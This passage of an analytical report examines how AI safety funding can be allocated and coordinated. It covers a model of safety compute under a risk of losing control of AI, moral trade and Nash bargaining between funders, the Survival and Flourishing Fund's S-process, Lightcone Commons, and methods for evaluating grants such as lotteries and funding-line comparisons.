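Gan uses a model to study where an AI company should get extra computing power for safety. The company starts by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. In the model, the chance of losing control of AI during those months is 75%.

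That probability comes from *cumulative hazard*, written H, which adds up the danger over the whole period:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75% probability corresponds to H of about 1.39. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Half of the starting rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Tripling that share to about 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

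A regulator can take the extra computing power from customers or from capability research. In the model, customers can lose services worth up to 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months. Gan starts from the best constant split that only customers pay for, which gives safety 14.77% and customers 35.2%, and works out the effect of moving one more percentage point to safety:

| Effect of one more percentage point for safety | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
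|---|---|---|
| Reduction in H | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| Delay in finishing | none | 0.11 months |
| Cost to customers if they can use the computing power that research later frees | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Cost to customers if they cannot | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Losses are measured in units of customer service, and the regulator's total allowance is 3.61 units. Taking computing power from capability research reduces the danger more because it gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research no longer needs after the 18 months.

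If customers could use all of that computing power, their share would jump from 35.2% to 95% at the end. They would then lose a lot from a delay, so taking computing power from them would be cheaper than taking it from research. If they could use no more than their original 45%, taking it from research would be cheaper. Customers become the cheaper source when their final share exceeds 63.5%. Research becomes the cheaper source if capability research starts with more than about 64% of computing power. Gan notes that, according to one leading company's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. That would favour taking computing power from research, though some of the spending may go to other internal uses.

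In Gan's main result, the extra computing power comes from customers, and more of it is used early. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers value computing power more later, when the models are better. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

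Both the 75% and the strength of safety research come from judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% in a worked example and judged that a stricter safety regime would lower it to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match that drop. As a result, a year of safety research at the original 5% share removes about 64% of all later danger, and no experiment supports a figure like that.

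When the probability falls from 75% to 51%, H falls by about half, from 1.39 to 0.71. If the probability starts at 25% and the pause would cut it to 10%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. H again falls by about half, but the probability falls by 11 percentage points instead of 24. Weaker safety research would reduce the gain in both cases. If safety research were a tenth as productive as assumed, slowing capability research alone would increase the danger, because the extra months of exposure would outweigh the extra knowledge. Gan calls the results a conditional scenario, not an estimate of the real probability.

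Customers lose services under the policy, and health may suffer too if some of them use AI for medical research. In the model, slowing capability research can make the world safer and also give customers more in total, but only if customers are so much worse off after the 18 months than before that a delay helps them. Neither case in the table meets that condition.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a spillover matters. On Gan's assumptions, each month of safety research at its original share removes about 8% of later danger. A safety project that brought every stage of AI progress forward by a month would eliminate a month of that research, so it would have to cut the danger by about 8% to offset the loss, or somewhat less if AI also spent less time at dangerous levels of capability.

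## Agreements between funders who value different things

A foundation's leaders can order a swap of money between two of its budgets, but independent funders have to agree to a swap, even if they disagree about which goals matter. Ord (2015) argues in *Moral Trade* that this disagreement can make a deal possible, because each side may be able to do something the other cares about a lot while giving up little itself.

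In the first example in Toby Ord's "Moral Trade", Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he gives up meat because Victoria will then give several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Both think the deal makes the world better.

A trade can work even when two people want opposite things. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a fight over a gun control bill. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. If each believes their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each would expect the two political donations together to help their own side only as much as a single $500 donation. Each should still prefer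 Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

A website called Repledge tried to arrange such trades between Republican and Democratic donors in 2012. It closed before arranging any, apparently because of unresolved legal questions about political donations. Ord knows of nothing that would stop a similar site for donations that aren't election contributions.

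A voluntary deal has to be at least as good for each party as the *default*, which is what would happen without the deal. This rules out some efficient allocations. Suppose two funders each have enough money for half an institute. Separately, they can pay for smaller projects that each funder scores at 4. Together, they could build either funder's preferred institute, which that funder would score at 10 and the other at 3. Neither will accept a 3 in place of a 4, but both might agree to toss a coin for whose institute they build, which gives each an average score of 6.5. Or the funder that gets its institute could move some of its other donations to a charity the other prefers.

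### A trade between two funders

Suppose funders A and B both pay for safety and health, at these returns:

| What $1 million buys | Safety | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Funder A | 4 | 2 |
| Funder B | 3 | 6 |

If A moves $1 million from health to safety, safety gains 4 units and health loses 2. If B moves $1 million from safety to health, safety loses 3 and health gains 6. Together, the moves add 1 unit of safety and 4 of health.

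If both funders valued a unit of each goal equally, they wouldn't need an agreement, because A would gain 2 units overall from its own move and B would gain 3 from its own. But suppose A cares mostly about health and B mostly about safety, which is why each has been funding a goal that the other can advance more cheaply. A would then see its own move as a loss unless B moved too.

They also have to agree on how much to move. If A moves $1 million, B can move between about $330,000 and about $1.33 million. The whole gain goes to safety (3 units) at the lower figure and to health (6 units) at the higher one. B would prefer the lower figure and A the higher one, and they could lose the whole gain if they fail to agree on a number.

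Lawyers and due diligence cost money as well. If each funder spends $100,000 of its $1 million on making the agreement, the gain falls to 0.6 units of safety and 3.4 of health. At $250,000 each, the safety gain disappears. If B then moved only $750,000, safety would gain 0.75 units and health would gain 1, after costs. These costs matter less for large trades, since a contract for $10 million needn't cost ten times as much as one for $1 million.

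A broken promise does more damage:

| | B moves $1 million | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A moves $1 million** | +1 safety, +4 health | +4 safety, −2 health |
| **A breaks its promise** | −3 safety, +6 health | no change |

If A cares only about health, it does better by breaking its promise whatever B does. Health gains 6 instead of 4 if B keeps its promise, and stays level instead of losing 2 if B doesn't. If B cares only about safety, it has the same incentive, since safety gains 4 instead of 1 if A keeps its promise, and stays level instead of losing 3 if A doesn't. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because if both break their promises, they lose an agreement that would have helped them both.

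### Trust and threats

Ord calls confidence that the other side is keeping its promise *factual trust*. Funders can build it by checking each other's grants every year and ending the deal if one of them cheats. They could also each put a deposit in escrow and lose it if caught cheating. A funder that cares about only one goal keeps $1 million for that goal by cheating, so its deposit must exceed $1 million if the other side is sure to find out, or $2 million if the chance of being caught is one in two. A cheaper protection is to trade in steps of $100,000, so that A can lose only 0.2 units of health before it discovers the cheating.

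*Counterfactual trust* is harder to build, because it concerns what the other side would have done without a deal. Suppose B had already decided to move its $1 million to health. The agreement then changes only A's behaviour, and A gives up 2 units of health and gets little that it values in return. A can't tell from B's accounts what B would have done, and B may not know either. Ord thinks the problem is smallest when the deal is short and the parties know each other well.

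Trade can also reward bad behaviour. For example, someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if they thought the offers were making things worse.

A deal that both funders prefer to the alternative does not seem to be an improvement if the alternative is a threat made to extract payment. Suppose a funder with no interest in a safety bill threatens to spend $1 million opposing it, which would reduce safety by 3 units. A safety funder pays it $500,000 to stay out, using money that would otherwise have bought 1.5 units of safety. Both prefer this to the campaign, but safety is still 1.5 units lower than if nobody had made the threat. Paying may make sense for each victim, even though nobody would have a reason to make such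 threats if all victims refused to pay. A deal should therefore count as an improvement only if both sides prefer it to what would have happened if neither had hoped to be paid.

Even an honest deal can hurt outsiders. If A and B fund their swap by dropping a biosecurity charity they had both supported, both may be pleased with the result even though biosecurity loses funding.

### Rules for pooled donations

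Fifty donors can't easily negotiate with each other the way two funders can, so they need a rule for dividing their money. *Funding Public Projects* (2020), by Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt, Dominik Peters and colleagues, studies such rules. Each donor contributes to a pool and reports how much they value a dollar spent on each project, and the rule divides the whole pool among the projects. A donor's score is the sum, over all projects, of the money the project receives times the value the donor puts on a dollar spent there.

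The *Nash product rule* chooses the division that makes the product of the donors' scores as large as possible:

maximise *u*₁^*C*₁ × *u*₂^*C*₂ × …

Here *u* is a donor's score and *C* is their contribution, so larger donors have more influence. The idea comes from John Nash's 1950 solution to bargaining problems.

Suppose two donors give $1 million each. One values $1 million spent on AI safety at 1, and the other values $1 million spent on health at 1. Neither places any value on spending on the other's preferred cause, but both value $1 million spent on biosecurity at 0.8.

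| | Safety | Health | Biosecurity | Safety donor's score | Health donor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives alone | $1m | $1m | $0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash product, honest reports | $0 | $0 | $2m | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Nash product, safety donor claims biosecurity is worth only 0.25 | $0.67m | $0 | $1.33m | 1.73 | 1.07 |
| Nash product, both claim 0.25 | $1m | $1m | $0 | 1 | 1 |

If both donors report honestly, the rule finds the project they both like and raises both scores by 60%. But either donor can do better by pretending to dislike that project, because the rule then compensates that donor with money for their favourite. If both pretend, their scores return to where they started.

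The rule also protects minorities. Suppose four donors give $1 million each, three of whom approve only of safety and one only of health. Giving all the money to the most popular project would leave the health donor with nothing. The Nash product rule spends $3 million on safety and $1 million on health. *Funding Public Projects* calls the general guarantee *average fair share*. If x% of the donors all approve of the same project, then those donors will, on average, see at least x% of the money go to projects they approve of. Donors also do better by joining than by staying out.

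| Rule | Efficient? | Fair to minorities? | Safe from false reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each donor gives alone | No | Yes | Yes, since nobody reports anything |
| The project with the most approval votes gets everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | No |

In *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (2021), Brandl, Brandt, Peters and Stricker proved that when donors cast approval votes, no efficient rule can both prevent donors from gaining by false reports and guarantee each donor that some money goes to a project they approve. Brandl and colleagues consider the Nash product rule a prime candidate for real use, although donors can manipulate it. They may be right for donors who know each other and would notice a suspicious report, but the rule seems riskier for a large pool of strangers.

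### The same bargain inside one funder

A single funder unsure which moral view is correct can treat each view as a separate donor. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine parts of one person, each committed to a different moral theory, bargaining over what the person should do. Rethink Priorities' model similarly uses Nash bargaining to divide money among causes.

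The main attraction of Nash bargaining is that it doesn't require putting the views on a common scale. Suppose a funder with $10 million is 70% confident in a view that values only health and 30% confident in one that values only safety, and returns are constant. If the funder maximises expected value, all $10 million goes to one goal, and which goal can depend on the choice of units, as in Open Philanthropy's chicken example. If it maximises the Nash product, with its confidence in each view as the exponent, it gives $7 million to health and $3 million to safety. Multiplying one view's scores by 1,000 raises the product for every possible split by the same proportion, so the funder still chooses the same split.

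But bargaining needs a default, and that calculation assumes that each view gets nothing if talks fail. If the default is instead the funder's current split of $9 million for health and $1 million for safety, the bargain can't change anything, because there is one pot and one programme per goal, so any change would leave one view worse off. Ord points out that moral uncertainty has no equivalent of the default in a trade between people. The funder therefore has to choose one, and in this example that choice determines the whole split.

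### From value curves to grants

The largest working example of coordination between AI safety donors is the *S-process*, short for "simulation process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to turn the opinions of several evaluators, called recommenders, into grants. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing the value of each additional dollar. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value falls in between. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then has the recommenders take turns, each giving to the application where they value the next dollar most.

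Suppose two recommenders, Ruth and Tom, have $200,000 each and give it away in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much they value each step.

| | Ruth, first $100,000 | Ruth, second | Tom, first $100,000 | Tom, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Policy group | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Training course | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

1. Ruth gives $100,000 to the lab, which she values at 10.
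2. Tom gives $100,000 to the course, which he values at 9.
3. Ruth values more money for the lab at 6 and the first money for the policy group at 7, so she funds the policy group.
4. Tom also likes the lab, but it already has its first $100,000 and he values the next at only 3. He gives a second $100,000 to the course, which he values at 4.

The course receives $200,000 even though Ruth thinks it is worthless. The system is designed to allow this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says that the system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that everyone mildly likes. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, but others can still make it.

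The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders. It might send its first dollars through Ruth, and start using Tom when Ruth's next grant looks weaker than Tom's first. The recommenders discuss their assessments and revise their curves between simulations. At the end, the funder can adjust the amounts or ignore the result.

Since 2024, the process has also included a "synthetic mean recommender", which averages everyone's curves. In that year's round, the AI Futures Project received $71,000 from the main group of recommenders, $352,000 from a group concerned with freedom, and $82,000 from the synthetic recommender, for a total of $505,000. A fast *speculation grant* of $190,000, which it had already received, counted towards that total, leaving $315,000 to be paid.

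### A second funder in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2026 round with Jaan Tallinn as the only funder, and Dustin Moskovitz joined later. Manifund calls this the fund's first round with more than one funder, but the fund's 2023 announcement lists two, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

The second funder only added another set of curves to the algorithm, but the amounts changed much more. The fund had expected the main round to distribute $14–28 million, but it recommended $63.13 million. Tallinn's share alone, $34.10 million, is above the original range, so the second funder accounts for only part of the increase. The group of recommenders concerned with freedom had expected to allocate $2–4 million but allocated $31.22 million, more than twice as much as the main group.

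Ethan Ashkie runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, which operates the process. Manifund quotes him admitting that the round "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company also declined to handle some grants that recommenders had wanted. It says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

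The company had asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. It now says the panel's advice isn't binding and that it was wrong to say in some earlier messages that the panel could veto grants. If recommenders think outsiders might block their choices, they can't tell how much their curves will count.

Recommenders were also short of time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, says that the round had more than 200 applications and that the fund asks recommenders for about 30 hours of work. That leaves about nine minutes per application, before any meetings. He spent more than 30 hours and still felt rushed. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by another 2026 recommender, calls the process slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders, but guesses that its grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same money. If this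 one person's guess is right, improving the process could be worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

### How Lightcone Commons differs

Lightcone Commons, a new platform for grant rounds, keeps the basic S-process and opens it to more funders. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) invites anyone who might give at least $50,000 in a round. Funders can bring their own evaluators and can leave until they lock in their choices. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, which should help with the shortage of time.

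Nobody on the platform can veto another funder's grant. The platform's nonprofit and its company can refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly. Habryka planned a round every three months and, according to Manifund, now aims for one a month. A round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months.

*Lightcone Commons* states the method as two principles. Funders pay for what they value most, and when several want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their giving budgets. If two funders each have a budget of $1 million, and one wants a project to get $100,000 while the other wants it to get $150,000, each pays $50,000 towards the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the last $50,000.

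To deal with factual trust, the platform asks funders who have locked in their choices to pay within two months, and permanently bans any who don't. The threat of a ban should work on a foundation that expects to take part for years, but a donor who plans to give only once has little to lose from a ban.

The platform charges 5% on top of each grant, with discounts for large funders. If A and B paid 5% on the money they moved in the earlier example, the trade would still add about 0.8 units of safety and 3.7 of health. The first round's grants are harder to judge because Lightcone Commons hadn't published a list of recipients by 1 November.

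### Waiting for someone else to pay

When two funders like the same project, each benefits no matter who pays, so each has a reason to let the other pay. Ruth could take advantage of this by claiming that the lab's first $100,000 is worth only 4 to her. The algorithm would then spend all her money on the policy group, and Tom would pay for the lab. By her real values, Ruth's total would rise from 17 to 22, while Tom's would fall from 21 to 17. But if Tom also hid his interest in the lab, neither would fund it, and Ruth's total would fall to 12 and Tom's to 13.

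*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes insisting on being the funder of last resort as "defecting". Mowshowitz also worries that if donors help only when a project is about to collapse, charities gain by putting their best work at risk, and those that manage their money carefully lose out. Waiting isn't always selfish, though. If Tom had nothing else worth funding, both goals could benefit from Ruth letting him pay for the lab.

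Funders gain less by hiding their interest when they split the cost. Under Lightcone Commons' rule, Ruth and Tom would each pay $50,000 of the lab's first $100,000. Ruth would get 20 units by being honest and 22 by hiding her interest, so lying would gain her 2 units instead of 5. Her lie would also be harder to conceal, because other funders and evaluators can see her priorities by default. Mowshowitz, an evaluator on the platform, thinks people can game the system a little, but not without making it obvious.

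A funder can also make its gift conditional on contributions from others. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if other funders put in another $10 million, so they couldn't leave him to fund the round alone. Funders who support the same charities can decide in a fixed order. In 2023, Lightspeed Grants, another programme that Tallinn funded, set its grant amounts before the Survival and Flourishing Fund did, so that the fund could take them into account and avoid paying twice.

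Some projects can't wait for funders to agree. Lightcone Commons lets funders give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from that round refills the budget. Someone who acts early therefore doesn't bear the cost alone unless the other funders decide the project wasn't worth supporting.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also offers matching pledges, such as $2 for every $1 that a charity raises elsewhere. These pledges give outside donors a reason to give more only if the donors believe that the charity wouldn't otherwise get the matching money.

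## Evidence that would reveal a missed improvement

A change that advanced AI safety without setting back health would be easy to support, so it would be strange if one were available and nobody had made it. Foundation staff work on grants full time, so anyone who claims to have found an improvement they missed should be able to explain why they missed it.

Holden Karnofsky raised this sort of doubt in "Broad market efficiency", a 2013 post on GiveWell's blog. Bargains are rare on the stock market because many capable, well-funded people are looking for them, and giving can work the same way. If several large foundations want what a charity offers, the charity probably isn't a neglected bargain. Missed opportunities should be more common where few capable people share the donor's goal.

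In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes three situations in which good opportunities can stay untaken even when capable people are around:

- The people who decide don't benefit from deciding well.
- Somebody knows about the opportunity but can't prove it to the people who decide.
- Everyone would gain if they all changed together, but nobody gains by changing alone.

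Mistakes also last longer when nobody can profit by correcting them. A trader who spots an underpriced share buys it, which pushes the price up, but a researcher who spots a bad grant earns nothing by pointing it out.

All three situations seem common in grantmaking. Malaria patients and future generations don't choose the grants meant to help them. Lightcone Commons says there are very few reliable ways to tell good grants from bad ones, and applicants can game most of them (though it charges for evaluating grants, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty). Each funder would rather give after the others have paid.

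Funders do look for missed opportunities within AI safety. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said that a staff shortage had limited its technical safety grants. But when his team looked for projects it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent, ready ones it found.

Far fewer people look for improvements across goals than within one. *Doing Prioritization Better* estimates how ten organisations linked to effective altruism divide their prioritization work. The equivalent of about 198 full-time staff compare projects within one cause, about 20 compare whole causes, and about 4 compare particular projects across causes. The classification is rough, but it makes a missed gain from moving money between goals more plausible than one from moving money within a goal.

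### What each kind of evidence can show

To confirm an improvement, an analyst needs to compare what happened after a grant with what would have happened without it. Model-based estimates and inconsistent exchange rates can suggest where to look, but they can't provide that comparison. The table ranks the evidence that can help, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Use on AI safety grants |
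|---|---|---|
| Partial lottery | Average effect of funding a good but not outstanding project | No published case found |
| Funding-line comparison | Effect of a grant on applicants who only just got one | No published case found |
| Sudden funding shock | Effect of gaining or losing money on a whole group | No published case found |
| Later evaluation of funded and refused projects | What happened to each project, but not why | Mostly funded projects only |
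| Endorsements and forecasts | What informed people expect | Several cases in 2026 |

### Drawing lots among fundable proposals

In a *partial lottery*, reviewers fund the clearly excellent proposals, refuse the clearly bad ones and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used draws for some of its grants since 2013, and the British Academy has tried them for small research grants. Because only chance decides who wins a draw, any later difference between winners and losers that is too big to be chance must come from the grant.

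A funder that helps people move into AI safety could award grants by lottery and compare how many winners and losers still work in the field two years later. Suppose 30% of the losers do, and a grant raises that to 50%. The funder would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a grant raises the share only to 40%, the funder would need about 350 in each group.

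Most rounds are smaller than that. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If it had chosen those 60 from the shortlist by lottery, it could usually have detected only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more between the funded and unfunded groups. Pooling four similar rounds would lower that threshold to about 14 points.

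Losing applicants can also find money elsewhere. If 40% of them do, a 20-point effect of funding shows up as a difference of only 12 points between winners and losers, and the study needs almost three times as many people to detect it. The blog Astral Codex Ten funded 33 projects directly in its 2024 round and let the other applicants seek investors, who would share in any later prize for good results. Manifund, which hosted the market, reports that investors put about $50,000 into 12 of these projects. They received roughly $4,000 each, compared with $41,000 for the projects the blog funded directly, so a study would still have had a large difference in funding to work with.

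Reviewers may object that a draw wastes their judgement, and it does if they can tell which of the middling proposals are better. The funder can also use the draw to test whether they can, by checking whether winners with higher scores go on to do better.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a funding line

A funder that won't draw lots can still learn from its near misses. If reviewers score every application and fund those above a line, applicants just above and just below it should be very similar apart from the money. A sudden jump in results at the line is then probably the effect of funding. (Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity*.)

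Funders often make exceptions to the funding line, so analysts must adjust for them. Suppose applicants just below the line publish 3 papers on average and those just above it publish 4.2. If crossing the line raises the chance of a grant from 10% to 70%, then a 60-percentage-point increase in that chance produced 1.2 extra papers per applicant, and one grant adds about 2 papers (1.2 / 0.6).

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this approach in "The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity" (2011) to study applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attribute this to researchers who missed out finding other money and carrying on.

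Sabrina Howell found a much larger effect in "Financing Innovation" (2017), a study of US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and she compared companies ranked just above and just below the cutoff. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. It also increased patents and revenue, and helped most when a company had few other sources of money.

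AI safety grants probably include both kinds of case. An established laboratory with several interested funders is like Jacob and Lefgren's researchers, so another grant to it may mostly free up another funder's money. Someone leaving a job to start a first project is more like Howell's small companies.

To run such a study, a funder has to score every applicant before deciding, follow a fixed cutoff most of the time, and track the applicants it rejects. The Long-Term Future Fund would have struggled to do this. In its 2019 round, its managers combined independent votes with discussion until they agreed (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), and the fund later commented that each manager could choose whether to make a numerical estimate (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023).

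The data from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) look more promising, because the fund bases its recommendations on numerical estimates of what each extra dollar is worth. But more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds got a speculation grant, so a study would mostly compare applicants who got more money with applicants who got less. BlueDot Impact may be the best funder to study. It had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200, though a study would also need its scores for rejected applicants.

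A funding-line study needs more applicants than a lottery because scores and funding rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If scores follow a bell curve with the line in the middle, it needs about 2.75 times as many, or roughly 500 applicants instead of 180 to detect the 20-point effect.

These comparisons suit a funder that chooses among applications and wants to know what its next dollar would buy. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes lightly fictionalised projects that the fund narrowly accepted or refused, such as a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception. The fund says that more donations would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. A study of applicants near this boundary would measure the return on those donations.

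A study of near misses can't cover projects that nobody proposed. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* rejects the idea that a grantmaker's impact comes only from yes-or-no decisions about marginal proposals. Hazell describes how grantmakers also plan new organisations and look for founders. An organisation they never plan won't appear among the refused applicants.

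### Sudden gains and losses of money

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its Future Fund stopped paying, and many safety groups lost money for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. An analyst could compare them with similar groups that had other funders. Suppose the groups that lost money went from 10 research reports a year to 6, while the others went from 10 to 9. The lost money would then account for 3 of the 4 missing reports.

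The real comparison would be much messier. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX money, which reduced the effect of the loss. It also paused most of its new grants for long-term causes while it reconsidered its standards, so groups that had never taken FTX money were affected too. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, which changed how many people wanted to work on AI safety and who wanted to fund it.

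The sample is also small. With 20 organisations in each group, and changes in output that typically vary by 50 percentage points between organisations, a study could usually detect only a difference of about 44 points or more. Such a study might show that the collapse severely reduced its grantees' output, but probably not what the last 10% of their budgets had achieved.

Unexpected funding can also provide evidence. The Long-Term Future Fund received about $715,000 in unexpected money during its 2019 round and reopened applications for two weeks. An analyst could compare what it funded before and after receiving the money, but one round is too small a sample, and the people who applied late may have differed from those who applied on time. The later drop in the fund's grants is even harder to use. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 and 20 in 2025, but a fund can make fewer grants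 for reasons other than a shortage of money.

Another shock may be coming. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Funders could prepare by recording now which groups depend on which donors and what each group produces. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because a crash caused by a slowdown in AI would also change how much safety work is worth.

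### Going back to old grants

Looking back at old grants takes little effort, and several funders already do it. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove the value of a grant programme, because most of the value of giving comes from a few very successful grants. One of its examples is $143,000 given in 2023 to start the research group Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant.

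That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove much. A programme that picked at random from a strong group of applicants would have had some hits too. Timaeus also had four separate backers at Manifund, so it might well have found money elsewhere before long. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, describes the grant as speeding up the group's research by months. If that is right, it should get credit for those months and not for everything Timaeus did afterwards. (Richardson calls the whole review low-confidence.)

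A fairer evaluation would also cover refused projects, and would hide from the judges which projects got money and what their budgets were. In *Austin's Scores*, Austin put dollar values on a set of forecasting projects and said that any of these values could be off by a factor of two. He was more confident in his ranking, but felt that the money and time spent on each project had influenced him more than its results.

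Missing replies can make such a study unreliable. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* relies on grantees' own reports, and many hadn't replied, some because the request went to their spam folders. Suppose 24 of 40 grantees reply and 18 of them report success. The success rate among replies is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the other 16 succeeded.

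Detecting a change in the rate of rare successes also requires a large sample. If 5% of refused projects become big successes and funding raises that to 10%, the analyst needs about 430 funded projects and 430 refused ones to detect the difference. Even then, the funder presumably chose the funded projects because they looked better, so some of the difference would have appeared without the money.

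Forecasts can deal with part of that problem, because forecasters can estimate the outcome with and without a grant before anyone knows what happened. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* forecast outcomes for 18 AI safety proposals open at the end of July 2026, assuming no donation, a partial donation or full funding. One outcome was whether a sitting member of a parliament would sign a public campaign statement. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* predicted that extra money for Timaeus's old proposal would make little difference, since its researchers now have much larger funding. Anyone can check these forecasts later, but only for the amount a project actually received.

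### The projects that grantmaking.ai endorsed but didn't fund

The clearest recent sign of unmet demand is a $1 million grant round run in the summer of 2026 by grantmaking.ai, an initiative hosted by Manifund. According to Manifund, the round attracted 581 applications. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, and 33 projects received an average of $30,303 each. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from the round.

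This suggests that small projects are short of money, although the field as a whole is not. Funding another 58 at the same average would cost about $1.8 million, a thousandth of what philanthropists may give to AI safety in 2026. The field may have too few people to evaluate $30,000 projects. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, limited grantmaking capacity could delay much of the new funding for years. 80,000 Hours may have an interest in saying so, since it gets most of its money from Coefficient, which has been trying to recruit grantmakers. But the claim fits the large difference between what these projects need and what philanthropists may give.

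Other grant rounds also reject good projects for reasons besides money. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that 42 of 654 applicants got funding, and that some of the others were rejected because of conflicts of interest or because nobody could evaluate their ideas in enough depth.

The 58 projects don't show that a health budget's money would do more for AI safety than it does for health. The reviewers were judging work on AI risk, had no reason to compare it with malaria nets, and could endorse a project without giving anything up. Some of the projects may have received funding since, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai. Health also has unfunded work, and the Against Malaria Foundation is appealing for billions of dollars. If the $1.8 million came from a health programme that was using it well, health outcomes would get worse, however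 good the safety projects were.

Taking the $1.8 million from weaker safety grants is a better candidate for an improvement. Health spending wouldn't change, and safety would gain if the small projects achieve more than the grants they replace. Nobody has shown that they would, but most of the applications are public, so a researcher could follow both groups. The grantees promised public updates every quarter, though the researcher would have to contact the others.

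Even so, the reviewers presumably picked the 33 they thought best, and those would tend to do better anyway. If they had instead drawn 33 of the 91 by lot, the round could have detected an effect of about 30 percentage points, and three such rounds together could have detected one of 17 points.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment even when each estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper. An option can rank first because it is good or because the analyst overestimated it, and the top option's estimate is usually somewhat too high. If three options are equally good and each estimate has a typical error of 1 unit, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 units too high on average. This error grows with the number of options.

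The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar options, by more when the estimate is less reliable:

corrected estimate = average + *w* × (estimate − average)

*w* = (spread of true returns)² / [(spread of true returns)² + (typical error)²]

Suppose safety programmes produce 10 units per $1 million on average, their true returns have a standard deviation of 3, and estimates have a typical error of 6. Then *w* is 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2. If a new programme is estimated to produce 20 units, the corrected estimate is 12. Replacing an existing programme that reliably produces 13 would probably lose 1 unit per $1 million, although the first estimate implied a gain of 7.

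The curse also works in reverse on programmes that a reformer wants to cut, because a programme often looks like the worst one partly through bad luck in its evaluation. With the same numbers, an estimate of 4 units should be raised to 8.8. The raw estimates therefore overstate the gain from moving money from the lowest-rated programme to the highest-rated one, since they tend to understate what the first achieves and overstate what the second achieves. This is especially dangerous when the programme to be cut serves another goal, because a loss that looked negligible may not be.

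The correction depends on how much true returns vary, which nobody knows for AI safety. If they vary by 10 units instead of 3, *w* rises to about 0.74 and the new programme's corrected estimate is 17.4, well above the existing one's. Lotteries would also help, because they would show how much projects' returns really differ.

### When a study is worth its cost

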